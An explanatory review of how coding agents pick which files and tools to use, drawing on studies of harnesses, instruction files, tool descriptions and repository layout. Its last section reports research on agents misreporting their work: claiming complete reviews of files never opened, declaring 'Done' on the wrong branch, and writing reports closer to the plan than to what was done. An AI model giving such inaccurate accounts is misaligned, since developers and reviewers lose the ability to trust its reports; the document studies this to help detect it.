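# Why a coding agent read one file and not another: explanations, logs and reproducible decision records

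## How a coding agent comes to open a file

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software repository by calling tools to search the code, open and edit files, and run the tests. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot all work this way. The developer describes a task in ordinary words and usually leaves the agent to find the relevant code. In a large repository the agent opens only a small part of the files, and an ordinary run doesn't record what caused it to open one file and not another.

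Someone who asks about an agent's choice of file may want to know what the agent did, whether it would do the same again, or why it did it. Answering each question requires different evidence because of how the agent works, and following a single step from beginning to end helps show why.

### One step of the loop

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven such systems and defined an agent as a model plus a harness. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model one tool, a command line, while Claude Code has 43 tools. Despite these differences, ten of the eleven run a version of the same loop.

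Each pass through the loop begins with the context, which is everything the model receives at that step. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) lists its contents as standing instructions, the user's request, a description of the workspace, the conversation so far, the results of earlier tool calls, and definitions of the available tools. The harness decides what to include. If a developer has installed many extensions, the harness may shorten or rank the tool descriptions or drop some of them (Microsoft, *How AI coding agents actually use your technology*, 2026), and the model cannot call a tool whose description it never received.

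The harness may also add text that the user never sees. Hodgson (2025), in *Same Model, Different Results*, routed Claude Code's traffic through a logging proxy and found short reminders in the context that did not appear on screen. One named the file the user had open in the editor, with a note that it might or might not be related to the task. Such a reminder could plausibly influence which file the agent opens next.

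The model's only sources of information are its trained weights and this context. The harness that *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) builds from scratch therefore resends any information meant to shape the next response. Codex works similarly. According to Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), each request includes the conversation history, and the server does not need to retain the previous request.

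The model then processes the context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token that could come next it computes a probability. The software that runs the model draws one token according to these probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and the model computes again. A request to open a file is a run of such tokens in a format that the harness recognises, and its probability is a product:

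P(t₁ … tₙ | context) = p(t₁ | context) × p(t₂ | context, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | context, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The model can open the same file by writing many different texts. It might use a dedicated reading tool or a shell command, ask for the whole file or its first hundred lines, and write a paragraph of reasoning beforehand or none. The probability that the agent opens a given file next is the sum of the probabilities of all these texts. That sum has too many terms to compute, so in practice people estimate it by running the step many times and counting how often the agent opens the file.

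When the model finishes a response, the harness looks for a tool call in it, checks the arguments, runs the call and appends the result to the context. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in `README.md`. The model calls the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command, adds the call and the file's text to the list of items it sent before, and sends the longer list back to the model. This repeats until a response contains no tool call. The text of an opened file therefore stays in the input for the model's later choices, at least for a while.

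A file's text may not stay in the context, because a model can process only so many tokens in one call. The mainstream harnesses that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes check the context's length after each tool result and, above a threshold, replace older material with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Barbaste and colleagues found that Claude Code puts back up to five files after summarising, while Gemini CLI, Google's agent, keeps the most recent 30% of the history word for word. Codex uses a compaction service whose output, Bolin writes, includes an encrypted item, so a developer cannot read everything the model receives from then on. After compaction, the summary may contain only one sentence about a file the agent opened earlier, or nothing at all, and the agent may well open it again.

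### A ranking formula and a sampled choice

A search engine also picks some documents out of many, and its choice can be explained exactly. In an example from the documentation of OpenSearch's *Explain API*, a document in a small index receives a score of 0.315 for the query "computer". This is the product of a rarity factor of 0.693, because the term occurs in two of the four documents, and a frequency factor of 0.455, because it occurs once in a field of average length. Anyone with the index and the formula can recompute the score. Elastic's *Explain a document match result* describes a similar function for Elasticsearch that also covers documents that do not match the query. The score explains the ranking because nothing else determines the order, and lower-ranked documents have scores as well as the top one.

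The eleven coding-agent harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study find code with deterministic tools such as ripgrep, which returns every line matching a pattern. None of them uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to find code. Copilot in VS Code, which the study did not include, also offers semantic search. It scores some of its tools by comparing an embedding of the user's query with embeddings of the tools, and passes on the closest matches as candidates. A harness could store these scores and show them to anyone who asked.

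After a search, the model's output determines which file the agent opens. The model's arithmetic is also fixed, and someone with access to the weights could run it again. But it applies billions of numbers to the whole context at once, and no line in it amounts to "prefer files whose names resemble the task". The run also doesn't produce a list of rejected files. Search results may name some of the files that the agent passed over, but if no search returned a file, its name may not appear anywhere.

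### One cent off

The following example and its numbers are invented. A developer gives an agent the task "invoice totals are one cent off". The agent searches the repository and finds `billing/totals.py`, `billing/rounding.py` and `tests/test_billing.py`. Given exactly this context, the probability that it opens `totals.py` next is 0.55, compared with 0.30 for `rounding.py` and 0.15 for the test file. The random draw selects `totals.py`, and the agent opens it. A real agent could also search again or open several files at once. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a harness that runs several tool calls from one response in parallel.

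Although `totals.py` is the most likely choice, the agent should open another file first in about 45 of 100 reruns. The chance that it opens `rounding.py` first at least once in two reruns is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. So "why `totals.py` and not `rounding.py`?" contains two questions. One is why the probabilities were 0.55 for `totals.py` and 0.30 for `rounding.py`, which depends on the context and the model's weights. The other is why this particular draw selected `totals.py`, which only chance explains.

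Suppose the developer now types "why that file?". The model replies that `totals.py` adds up the invoice lines, so the error most likely arises there. This post-hoc explanation answers the question, but it is new text, sampled from a context that now includes the developer's question and the full contents of `totals.py`. When the model produced the call, it had only the file's path and whatever lines the search had printed. The explanation may be right, but the way the model generated it doesn't guarantee that.

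The developer could instead look at the log, where the harness wrote a line when it ran the call: step 4, read file, `billing/totals.py`, success. This line shows what the agent did without relying on the model's account of itself, but it does not record the 0.30 for `rounding.py`.

Unlike the log line, a decision record keeps what a developer needs to run the step again, above all the exact context. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that an update to the harness can change the agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, so recording only the task and the repository would not be enough. Ordinary logs often lack the full context. Hodgson found that Claude Code's local history files hold less detail than the raw requests to the model, and that only the requests show all the hidden additions. With a full record, the developer can repeat the step 100 times and will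 see the agent open `totals.py` about 55 times, give or take five. This shows how often the choice recurs, but not whether the agent favoured the file because of its name, its place at the top of the search results or the word "totals" in the task.

Even together, the agent's explanation, the log and the reproducible decision record leave some questions unanswered. The log can confirm that the agent opened the file, and the record can show that it usually does, but the agent's stated reason remains untested.

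### What would test the reason

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the action, so that changing them would change the action. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a practical criterion based on this idea, that the explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats fully faithful explanations as unavailable and uses approximations built from the single most influential word of the input.

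In the billing case, suppose the model had said that it opened `totals.py` because the name matches the task. The developer can rename the file to `amounts.py` throughout the recorded context, run the step another 100 times and count how often the model opens it. This is a counterfactual test, which changes one thing and measures how the action changes over repeated samples. If the model still opens the file in about 55 of the 100 runs, the name was not the reason, even if the explanation sounded sensible.

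Another approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as which tool the model is about to call. This requires access to the activations, which developers who rent a model over the internet do not normally have.

### Who needs the answer

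Agent developers want such explanations for debugging. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares an agent's trajectory, the sequence of its actions and their results, to the execution trace of an ordinary program. Both record what happened, but a trajectory doesn't reveal causes the way an execution trace does, because a programmer can read the trace alongside the source code and find the branch that led to each line. The user study in *AgentStepper* (2026), a paper on an interactive debugger for such agents, shows how easily people move from asking what happened to asking why. One question was what feedback the agent got from its first test run and how this influenced its next action. The trajectory records the feedback, but it can only suggest, not establish, how that feedback influenced the agent.

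A reviewer can't see from the finished change how the agent arrived at it. Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *TrajMark* that substantially different trajectories can produce the same patch. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a reviewer who may be unable to tell from a compact change with passing tests whether another run would give the same result, or whether the riskiest decisions were ever in view. A reviewer of the billing fix would want to know whether the agent read the rounding rules before it changed a total.

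Reading also costs money, because each file adds to the input of the steps that follow. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 real software issues and found that input adds far more to the cost than output. The most expensive of the four runs on an issue typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the expensive runs repeatedly viewed the same files. Cutting what the agent reads does not always lower the cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tool output raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra steps to recover what had been removed.

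The most pressing case is a failure in which the agent never saw the relevant code. If the missing cent comes from `rounding.py` and the agent never opens that file, it may patch the symptom in `totals.py` and report success. Jarmak points out that if an early stage of the search leaves a file out of the candidates, no later stage can reach it. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 trajectories by hand and found that failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover.

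*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) has a separate category for failures in which the agent did not find or use the relevant code. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on large systems, counts each failed solution as one unit and uses fixed rules and a language model's judgement to divide it among the likely causes. The results are therefore estimates. Averaged over 28 agents, locating the code took the largest share, 30.9 units, compared with 25.3 for editing. The estimates vary with the harness. With the same four models, Codex had between 11.8 and 16.2 more units of localisation failure than Claude Code.

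## What changes which file or tool the agent picks

Whether an agent is more likely to open `totals.py` or `rounding.py` depends on its context and on the model's training. To find out which factors matter, some researchers analyze many finished runs to see what best predicts the next file. Others change one factor, such as an instruction file or a tool's description, and measure how the choices change. Changing one factor gives better evidence about causes, because something that predicts a choice well may not have caused it.

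### Paths the agent has just seen

He, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a predictive approach in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*. They gave Codex, running GPT-5.5, 499 tasks from 12 open-source repositories. In each task, the agent received a bug report and a snapshot of the code and had to name the files that needed changing. It named the right files in 94% of the tasks, so the results mostly describe successful searches.

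They compared two accounts of how an agent moves between files. The first is that it follows the code's dependencies, as a programmer chasing a bug often does, going from a file to the files it imports or those that use it. If so, a map of these links, called a dependency graph, should predict the next file. The second is that the agent goes to paths its tools have just printed. Raw logs don't separate the two well because a file's text often names the files it depends on, so both accounts can predict the same next file. Agents also return to files they have already opened, which inflates the accuracy of any predictor that uses the agent's history.

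He and colleagues removed the effect of returning to earlier targets by looking only at steps where the agent turned to something it had not visited before. These made up 67% of the 509 steps on which they could compare both accounts. Each predictor ranked its candidates for the next target and scored a hit if the real one was among its top three. A target missing from the candidates counted as a miss, so a predictor could not gain by covering only the easy cases. They also gave the graph as much advantage as they could, ranking files by closeness to all the files visited so far, not just the last one.

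| What the predictor used | Real target in its top three |
|---|---|
| Paths in the latest tool output, ranked by position | 32.6% |
| All paths printed so far, recent ones weighted more | 30.8% |
| All paths printed so far, weighted equally | 13.6% |
| Overall frequency in the repository | 7.2% |
| Closeness in the dependency graph | 5.8% |

Even guessing uniformly at random among all the paths printed so far did better than the graph. Of the new targets, 68.9% had already appeared in some earlier tool output, and half were in the latest one. Over an episode, the agent saw about 50 different files and visited between six and seven, so it was effectively choosing from far fewer files than the repository contained.

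Among the files an agent visited in one episode, however, 26.9% of the possible links in the graph existed, compared with 0.87% in random sets of the same size. To test whether the agent followed these links from one file to the next, He and colleagues shuffled the order of each episode's files. Consecutive files were directly linked 0.94 times as often in the real order as in the shuffled order, which is no more than chance. The agent therefore works in a connected part of the code but does not follow the links from file to file. Only 46.2% of the things the agent acted on corresponded to a point in the graph, so this conclusion covers less than half of its actions.

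These results show what predicts the agent's choice, but they don't establish what causes it. An agent that reads "one cent off" in a task may search for "round", see `rounding.py` in the results and open it. The file's appearance in the results predicts that the agent will open it, but the task's wording may explain both, and the agent might have guessed the path without seeing it. About three in ten new targets had not appeared in any output. The agent may have learned some of those paths in training, since nearly half the tasks concern Django, a web framework whose source code is widely available online.

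Right after a search, the predictors' top three guesses included the agent's next target 46.9% of the time, compared with 16.0% after the agent had read a file. When the next step was a new search query, the top three included it only 2.9% of the time. The query largely determines which paths the agent sees, but it was the step He and colleagues could predict least. If the agent opened `rounding.py` because of its place in the search results, a full explanation also has to cover why the agent searched for that word.

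### Instruction files

Developers can try to steer the agent before it searches. Many repositories now contain a file of notes for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness adds to the context. The notes typically describe the layout of the code and list the build and test commands.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four pairings of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on the same tasks with and without instruction files. For 300 tasks from well-known repositories that had no instruction file, the agent generated one. The other 138 tasks came from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written their own. The researchers ran these with no file, with a generated file and with the developers' file.

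Agents used tools far more often when the instruction file mentioned them. They used `uv`, a package manager for Python, 1.6 times per task when it was mentioned and fewer than 0.01 times when it was not. For tools specific to one repository, the averages were 2.5 and under 0.05 uses per task. Part of this gap may come from the projects themselves, because a project whose notes mention `uv` is probably set up to use it. But on identical tasks, adding an instruction file also increased the use of such tools, and agents ran more tests, searched more and read more files.

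Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps an agent took before it first touched any file that the real fix had changed. Instruction files did not meaningfully reduce that number for any agent, even though most of these files contained an overview of the repository. The number rose with GPT-5.1 mini because, according to the traces, the agent ran several commands to find the instruction file and then read it, sometimes more than once, although the harness had already placed its text in the context.

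An agent can directly carry out an instruction like "run the tests with `uv`". If an overview only gives the location of the billing code as `billing/`, the agent still has to choose a file, and a search would have found that folder anyway. This would explain the pattern, though the experiment did not test it. Generated files also raised the average cost by 20% on the well-known repositories and 23% on the others, without significantly changing how many tasks the agents solved.

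### Tool names and descriptions

The harness describes each tool to the model with a name, a short text and a list of parameters. When the tools do different things, the effect of these descriptions is hard to isolate, because the agent may simply be picking the right tool. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by offering only tools that could all do the job. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable web services, such as five weather services, and asked seven models 100 questions per group. They ran each question five times, rotating the list so that every service came first once.

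If the wording and the order made no difference, each service would receive a fifth of the calls. The distance from that ideal is the total variation distance:

δ = ½ × (|P₁ − 1/K| + |P₂ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

Here K is the number of services and Pᵢ is the share of calls that service i received. The result is the fraction of calls that would have to go elsewhere to make the shares equal. If one of five services gets 60% of the calls and the others get 10% each, the first differs from an equal 20% share by 40 points and the other four by 10 points each. These differences add up to 80 points, and half of that is a distance of 0.4. With five services the largest possible distance is 0.8, when one service gets every call.

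Averaged over the groups, the distance ranged from 0.249 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.370 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated the same measure for position in the list, and it ranged from 0.168 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.504 for DeepSeek. The models tended to pick earlier entries, and position mattered most in the groups where no service was a clear favourite.

They then altered the descriptions and measured how far the choices moved. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, replacing all descriptions and parameter texts with random characters moved the choices by 0.450. Scrambling only the most popular service's description moved them by 0.419, and swapping it with the least popular service's description moved them by 0.338. Changing only names had smaller and less regular effects, and changing only parameter texts had the smallest. GPT-3.5 reacted less strongly but also responded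 more to descriptions than to names. The effects varied between groups of services, with standard deviations around 0.2, and in some groups changing a description barely affected the choices.

Wording leaves much of the choice unexplained. A close match in meaning between the question and a service's description was the best predictor of that service's share, but a linear model using all seven measured features accounted for less than 40% of the variation. Training also affects the choice. When Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen3 model on text full of references to one service, that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. The context was the same before and after, so a developer could not have found the reason for the difference there.

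These were web services and the models are old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to a current coding agent. But a coding agent faces similar choices. It can often read a file with either a dedicated tool or a shell command, and its search results also come as an ordered list. In the data from He and colleagues, taking position into account raised the hit rate of the latest output from 29.7% to 32.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither study tested the effect of position directly by shuffling the search results that a coding agent received.

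### The design of the search and read tools

*LoLBench* found more localisation failures under Codex than under Claude Code with the same four models, but the two commercial harnesses differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, built six sets of tools that give the agent roughly the same abilities in different forms. The simplest offers only a command line. Another adds separate tools for searching, viewing and editing, and a third adds a search tool that accepts questions in ordinary language. In a fourth, the agent writes Python code for everything. The remaining two add a place to write hypotheses or free-form notes.

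Search tools that answer questions normally rely on a semantic index, which would have given the agent a new ability. Xu and colleagues avoided this by passing the question to a second copy of the same model, which searched with ordinary shell commands and returned the code it found. They ran three models on 65 real issues, ten times for each issue and set of tools, for a total of 11,700 trajectories.

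To measure how much repeated attempts differ in what they read, they used the Jaccard distance. For two attempts that read the sets of files A and B, it is

1 − (number of files in both A and B) / (number of files in A or B)

If the agent reads `totals.py` and `rounding.py` in one attempt at the billing task, and `totals.py` and the test file in another, the two attempts share one of three files, so the distance between them is about 0.67. The distance is 0 if the agent reads the same files in both attempts and 1 if the attempts have no files in common.

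Compared with the plain command line, only the ordinary-language search increased this distance for all three models. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the early searches, which varied more when the model could phrase a question than when it had to write a pattern for `grep`, a command that finds matching lines. This is consistent with the Codex episodes, where search queries were hard to predict. The second model probably contributes too, because it samples its own search commands, so identical questions can return different code. The wider search reached over 11% more of the relevant files, and more irrelevant ones.

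The final patches hardly became more varied, and the share of solved issues stayed about the same across the six sets of tools. Agents can therefore read noticeably different files and still arrive at similar fixes. Whether an agent reads `rounding.py` in a given run may not affect the result.

The Python tools change what counts as choosing a file. Agents using them needed 41.6% fewer steps, because one block of code can do the work of several tool calls. Such a block may loop over a whole directory and print every line that contains a certain word. The agent then receives text from perhaps dozens of files, but it chose only the directory and the word. It read each of those files because the file contained the word, so the more interesting question is why the agent wrote the loop that way.

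### File names and the shape of the repository

Agents often open very few files. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REPOMIRAGE*, ran eight models with the command-line harness Mini-SWE-Agent on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real GitHub issues. GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved, and at most three in 88.0%. File names and contents are obvious candidates for what led it to the right file so quickly.

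Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the repositories so that the programs behaved exactly as before but gave fewer hints. They made three changes:

- They replaced direct imports with a chain of four intermediate files, so that the import line no longer shows where the code comes from.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing, put a folder with its old name in its place to redirect to it, and added near-copies as decoys.
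- They moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

With all three changes, the average number of files the agents opened rose from 4.77 to 13.24, and the share of issues they solved fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. Each change alone also lowered the success rate. The number of files opened varied widely by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 17 files per issue in the original repositories to 25, while Qwen3-Coder-Next went from under 5 to nearly 27.

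The way a repository presents its code affects what agents read. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from the missing file name, partly because the count covers all three changes together. The changes also made more reading necessary, since an agent that wants to know what an import refers to now has to open several files instead of one, and a careful programmer would open them too. Renaming the file as in the billing example, without decoys or detours, would better isolate the effect of the name.

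The effect of hidden imports and the finding that the dependency graph does not predict the next file are both compatible with an agent that follows the text in front of it. The agent sees import lines in the files it has opened, as part of its tool output, but never receives the graph itself. Replacing `from billing.rounding import to_cents` with a reference to an intermediate file removes a path that the agent would otherwise have seen.

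*Evaluating Name-Only Directory Routing for One-Shot Code Search* (Bajaj, 2026) tests how well a language model can find relevant files from names alone. Bajaj gave the model the first 500 characters of an issue and a menu of the files and folders at the top of the repository, with a sample of the names further down. The model assigned a probability to each entry, and the program repeated this step inside the promising folders. The program never showed the model any code. Over 82 issues from 11 repositories, the first eight files proposed included on average 46.5% of the files that annotators had marked as relevant. A conventional keyword index over names and contents reached 35.2%, and a single `ripgrep` search reached 24.5%.

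When Bajaj restricted the keyword index to the paths, it found only 19.1%, so the model was evidently using information in the names that word matching misses, such as the connection between "one cent off" and a file called `rounding.py`. The folder hierarchy may not be what helped, because showing the model all paths in flat lists did better still, at 57.2%. However, that version used almost three times as many model calls and a different instruction, so the comparison is inconclusive. In the VS Code repository, the folder method found just 13%.

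This was a file finder, not a complete coding agent. A real agent can search several times and improve its keywords as it learns more, so the advantage over one fixed search is little evidence of how often agents pick files by name. Bajaj's result shows that agents could pick files by name with some success, so the name is worth testing as a cause whenever an agent goes straight to a file.

### One example in a prompt

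Developers usually see these influences in single cases, without a comparison group. *I Put One Example in a Prompt*, on wshoffner.dev, describes an experiment in which an agent had to explore the developer's repository through a web server. It could only fetch URLs and had no search tools. Over ten runs, the server logged 70 requests, 39 for directory listings and 31 for TypeScript files. The agent opened no Markdown files, although the repository contained a README, a description of the architecture and an `AGENTS.md` written to help agents explore it.

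He traced this to his own prompt, which explained that an address ending in a slash returns a directory listing and gave `/src/`, the source code folder, as an example. The agent started there and went on browsing folders. This explanation is plausible, especially because a listing of `/src/` shows what is inside that folder, so an agent that starts there may never see the names of documents stored at the top level.

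To check his explanation, the developer looked at the same agent doing the same task on a local copy of the repository. Its first command listed the directory and printed the beginning of `AGENTS.md`, and was written to avoid an error if the file didn't exist. So this agent does sometimes look for documentation. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the example, because the local agent also had normal file tools. On a command line, it can check for a file that may not exist as part of another command, whereas the web server requires a separate request. A direct test would repeat the ten runs with only the example removed or pointing somewhere else, but he doesn't report one. He says this was not a controlled study.

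The ten runs show that the behaviour was stable under this prompt, but they don't count as ten tests of the example, because all of them contained it. The log proves that the behaviour happened, which the agent's correct answers would not have revealed. The developer writes that without the log he would have concluded that agents ignore documentation when they read a repository remotely. A case like this can refute a general claim and suggest a cause to test. Without a comparison to runs that lack the example, it can't show that the example caused the behaviour or how often such an example would have the same effect elsewhere.

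### From an average to one file

Controlled experiments, by contrast, can establish that a factor matters across many runs, but not why the agent opened `totals.py` in one particular run. In that run, the file name shares a word with the task, the file came first in the search results, and the instruction file may have mentioned the billing folder. The studies give reason to suspect that each of these influenced the choice, but none measured their combined effect in this context.

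Even a precise measurement of how position affects the agent's choices wouldn't show whether position caused a particular one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent opens `totals.py` in 55 of 100 runs when the file comes first in the search results and in 40 of 100 when it comes last. Position then clearly has an effect. But if moving the file to the top never stops the agent from opening it, 40 of the 55 openings would have happened anyway, and only 15 depended on position. A developer looking at one of the 55 can't tell from the averages whether it is one of the 15.

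## What agents say afterwards about what they read and why

A developer who wants to know why the agent opened `totals.py` in a particular run can ask the agent. It will nearly always give an answer, usually one that sounds sensible. Often the developer has little else to go on. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) points out that when an agent works while its user is away, the user has to judge what it did and why from a record that the agent itself largely produced.

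### How the model produces the answer

The model answers "why that file?" the way it produces any other text, from the context with the question added at the end. It can use the task, the search results, the call that opened `totals.py`, the file's contents and everything the agent has done since, but it can't look up the reason because the run didn't store one.

When the model explains why it chose `totals.py`, it can also draw on more than the text of the transcript. To answer, it needs activations for every token in the transcript, and in the usual design each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the model and the earlier text are unchanged, the activations at the point of the choice are therefore the same as they were originally, apart from small numerical differences. The tokens of the answer can use these activations, so information about what led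 to the choice may still be available, and an explanation is not necessarily a guess just because it came later.

The model can easily lose this access. After compaction, it computes its activations from a summary instead of the original text. If the developer has switched models, the new model has to explain a choice the previous one made. Even with the full transcript, the activations contain nothing that explains the random draw. If the draw had selected `rounding.py`, the model would probably have answered the same question with an equally good reason for reading that file, perhaps that one-cent errors usually come from rounding.

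Ordinary training does not ensure that an agent's stated reason for opening a file is the real one. A model first learns to predict text, including many passages in which people give reasons for what they did, so it learns what a good reason sounds like. Later, its developers reward it for completing tasks and for giving answers that people or automated graders prefer. A grader would have to know the true reason to reward it, and normally nobody does, so a plausible explanation earns the same reward as a correct one. If a model were trained to predict its own behaviour, the grader could check the predictions against what the model did, but everyday explanations are not checked this way.

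Suppose the agent in the billing example says it opened `totals.py` because the file converts each invoice line to cents before adding the lines up. Even if this describes the file accurately, it can't have been the reason unless the conversion was in the lines the search had printed or the model knew the repository from training. Otherwise, the agent learned about the conversion by opening the file. An explanation given before the result arrives avoids this hindsight. In *EPISTEME* (2026), for example, the agent declares a type for every tool call, such as collecting information or testing a hypothesis, though the label is still the model's own text.

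The agent might also say, "I read `totals.py` and `rounding.py`, and I started with `totals.py` because its name matched the task." If the agent never opened `rounding.py`, a log that includes the tool results will show it, but no log entry can confirm or refute the agent's stated reason for starting with `totals.py`.

### Files the agent claims to have read

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misreport what they read. Its five review tasks included a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, a release check of 221 files and a review of 240 mathematical proofs. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews,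 so there were 1,140 runs in total. The material for every task fit into the context of all eight commercial models, so lack of space doesn't explain why they left files unread.

A program went through each transcript and counted a file as touched if the agent had received at least one line that appears in no other file. The line could come from a direct read, a search or a subagent (a helper to which the main agent had delegated part of the work). Even by this generous rule, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the runs.

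A language model then compared the agent's final message and written report with the list of untouched files. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in only 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading. By that measure, the share of incomplete runs that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When the researchers had the judging model assess each run eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs, which shows that it was consistent but not that its verdicts were right.

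In one audit of the billing service, Claude Fable 5 wrote that it had read the full source, roughly 2,300 lines in about 100 files, but it had seen no part of 59 of those files. The researchers had planted four defects in the code, three of them in files the agent never opened, and its report mentioned none of the four. Other reports contained no false statements but were still misleading. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file doesn't put its text into the context, and the agent had seen no part of 85 of the modules.

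Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade delegation to subagents. Requiring delegation reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 81% to 94%, mostly because of the Claude models. For the GPT models, that share was above 90% either way.

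The 67.9% figure doesn't apply to coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made the tasks large and interconnected partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. All five tasks were broad reviews. An agent fixing a one-cent error has no reason to read the whole repository, so it has less reason to claim that it did.

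Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look complete, because a grader who sees only the report can't tell whether the agent did the work. They didn't test this. They note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. If grading is the cause, an agent's stated reasons should be even less reliable than its statements about what it read, because a grader could at least check those statements against the log.

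### Reports from everyday work

Two studies looked at ordinary development work instead, using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded in their own repositories. These developers chose to log and publish their work, so they may not be typical. Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of the sessions.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 randomly sampled reports with records of the preceding work. One author marked the claims that the records contradicted or didn't support, and another checked the marks. They found at least one such claim in 162 reports (37.24%). This figure includes only the cases they could identify, because they lacked the evidence to resolve some claims.

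To find out what these claims look like, Yang and colleagues used a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had admitted the error. They classified 339 claims:

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done", but had pushed the change to a different branch from the one the pull request used |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items, but the directory contained ten |
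| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a suspicion about missing sound as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent cited a healthy deployment as proof of its fix, but the old version was still running |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two kinds. The shares also depend on what users notice. A user who tries a fix that doesn't work finds out quickly, but may never learn that the agent skipped a file. This may be one reason only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what the action had changed.

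A list of tool calls is not enough to detect most of these errors. The agent that reported "Done" did merge the changes, pass 225 tests and push a branch, but a reader can't see the error without knowing which branch the pull request followed. Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could do this checking. They gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the earlier records, along with instructions based on their categories. It caught 87% of the claims the annotators had marked as unfaithful, and the annotators had marked 91% of the claims it flagged. When simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%.

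Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its report covers. They treated the last message of each session as the report and matched each claim in it to at most one tool call. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the calls. The figure is low partly because of the method. The typical report made four claims about a session with 59 calls, so it could have covered only about 7% even if every claim had matched a different call. A sentence such as "I read the billing module" counts once even if the agent opened five files, and in a session with several requests, the last message may cover only the last one. The figure mostly reflects how short the reports are, but a developer who wants to know about a particular file will often find nothing about it in the report.

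Their other question was whether reports describe what the agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, and compared the sequences by their longest common subsequence (LCS). This is the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. They then calculated two quantities:

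divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (steps in the plan)

repair = [LCS(report, plan) − LCS(report, log)] / (steps in the report)

Suppose the agent in the billing example plans to read `totals.py`, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, then reads it again and stops, but reports that it read the file, fixed it and ran the tests. The log contains two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The report matches all three steps in the plan but only two in the log, so repair is (3 − 2)/3, also 0.33. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

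Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair value was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair. This could partly be a side effect of the measures, because a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report poorly, which raises both divergence and repair. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result but doesn't fully rule this out. The six action types also leave out file names, so the study can't show whether agents report reading files they had only planned to read.

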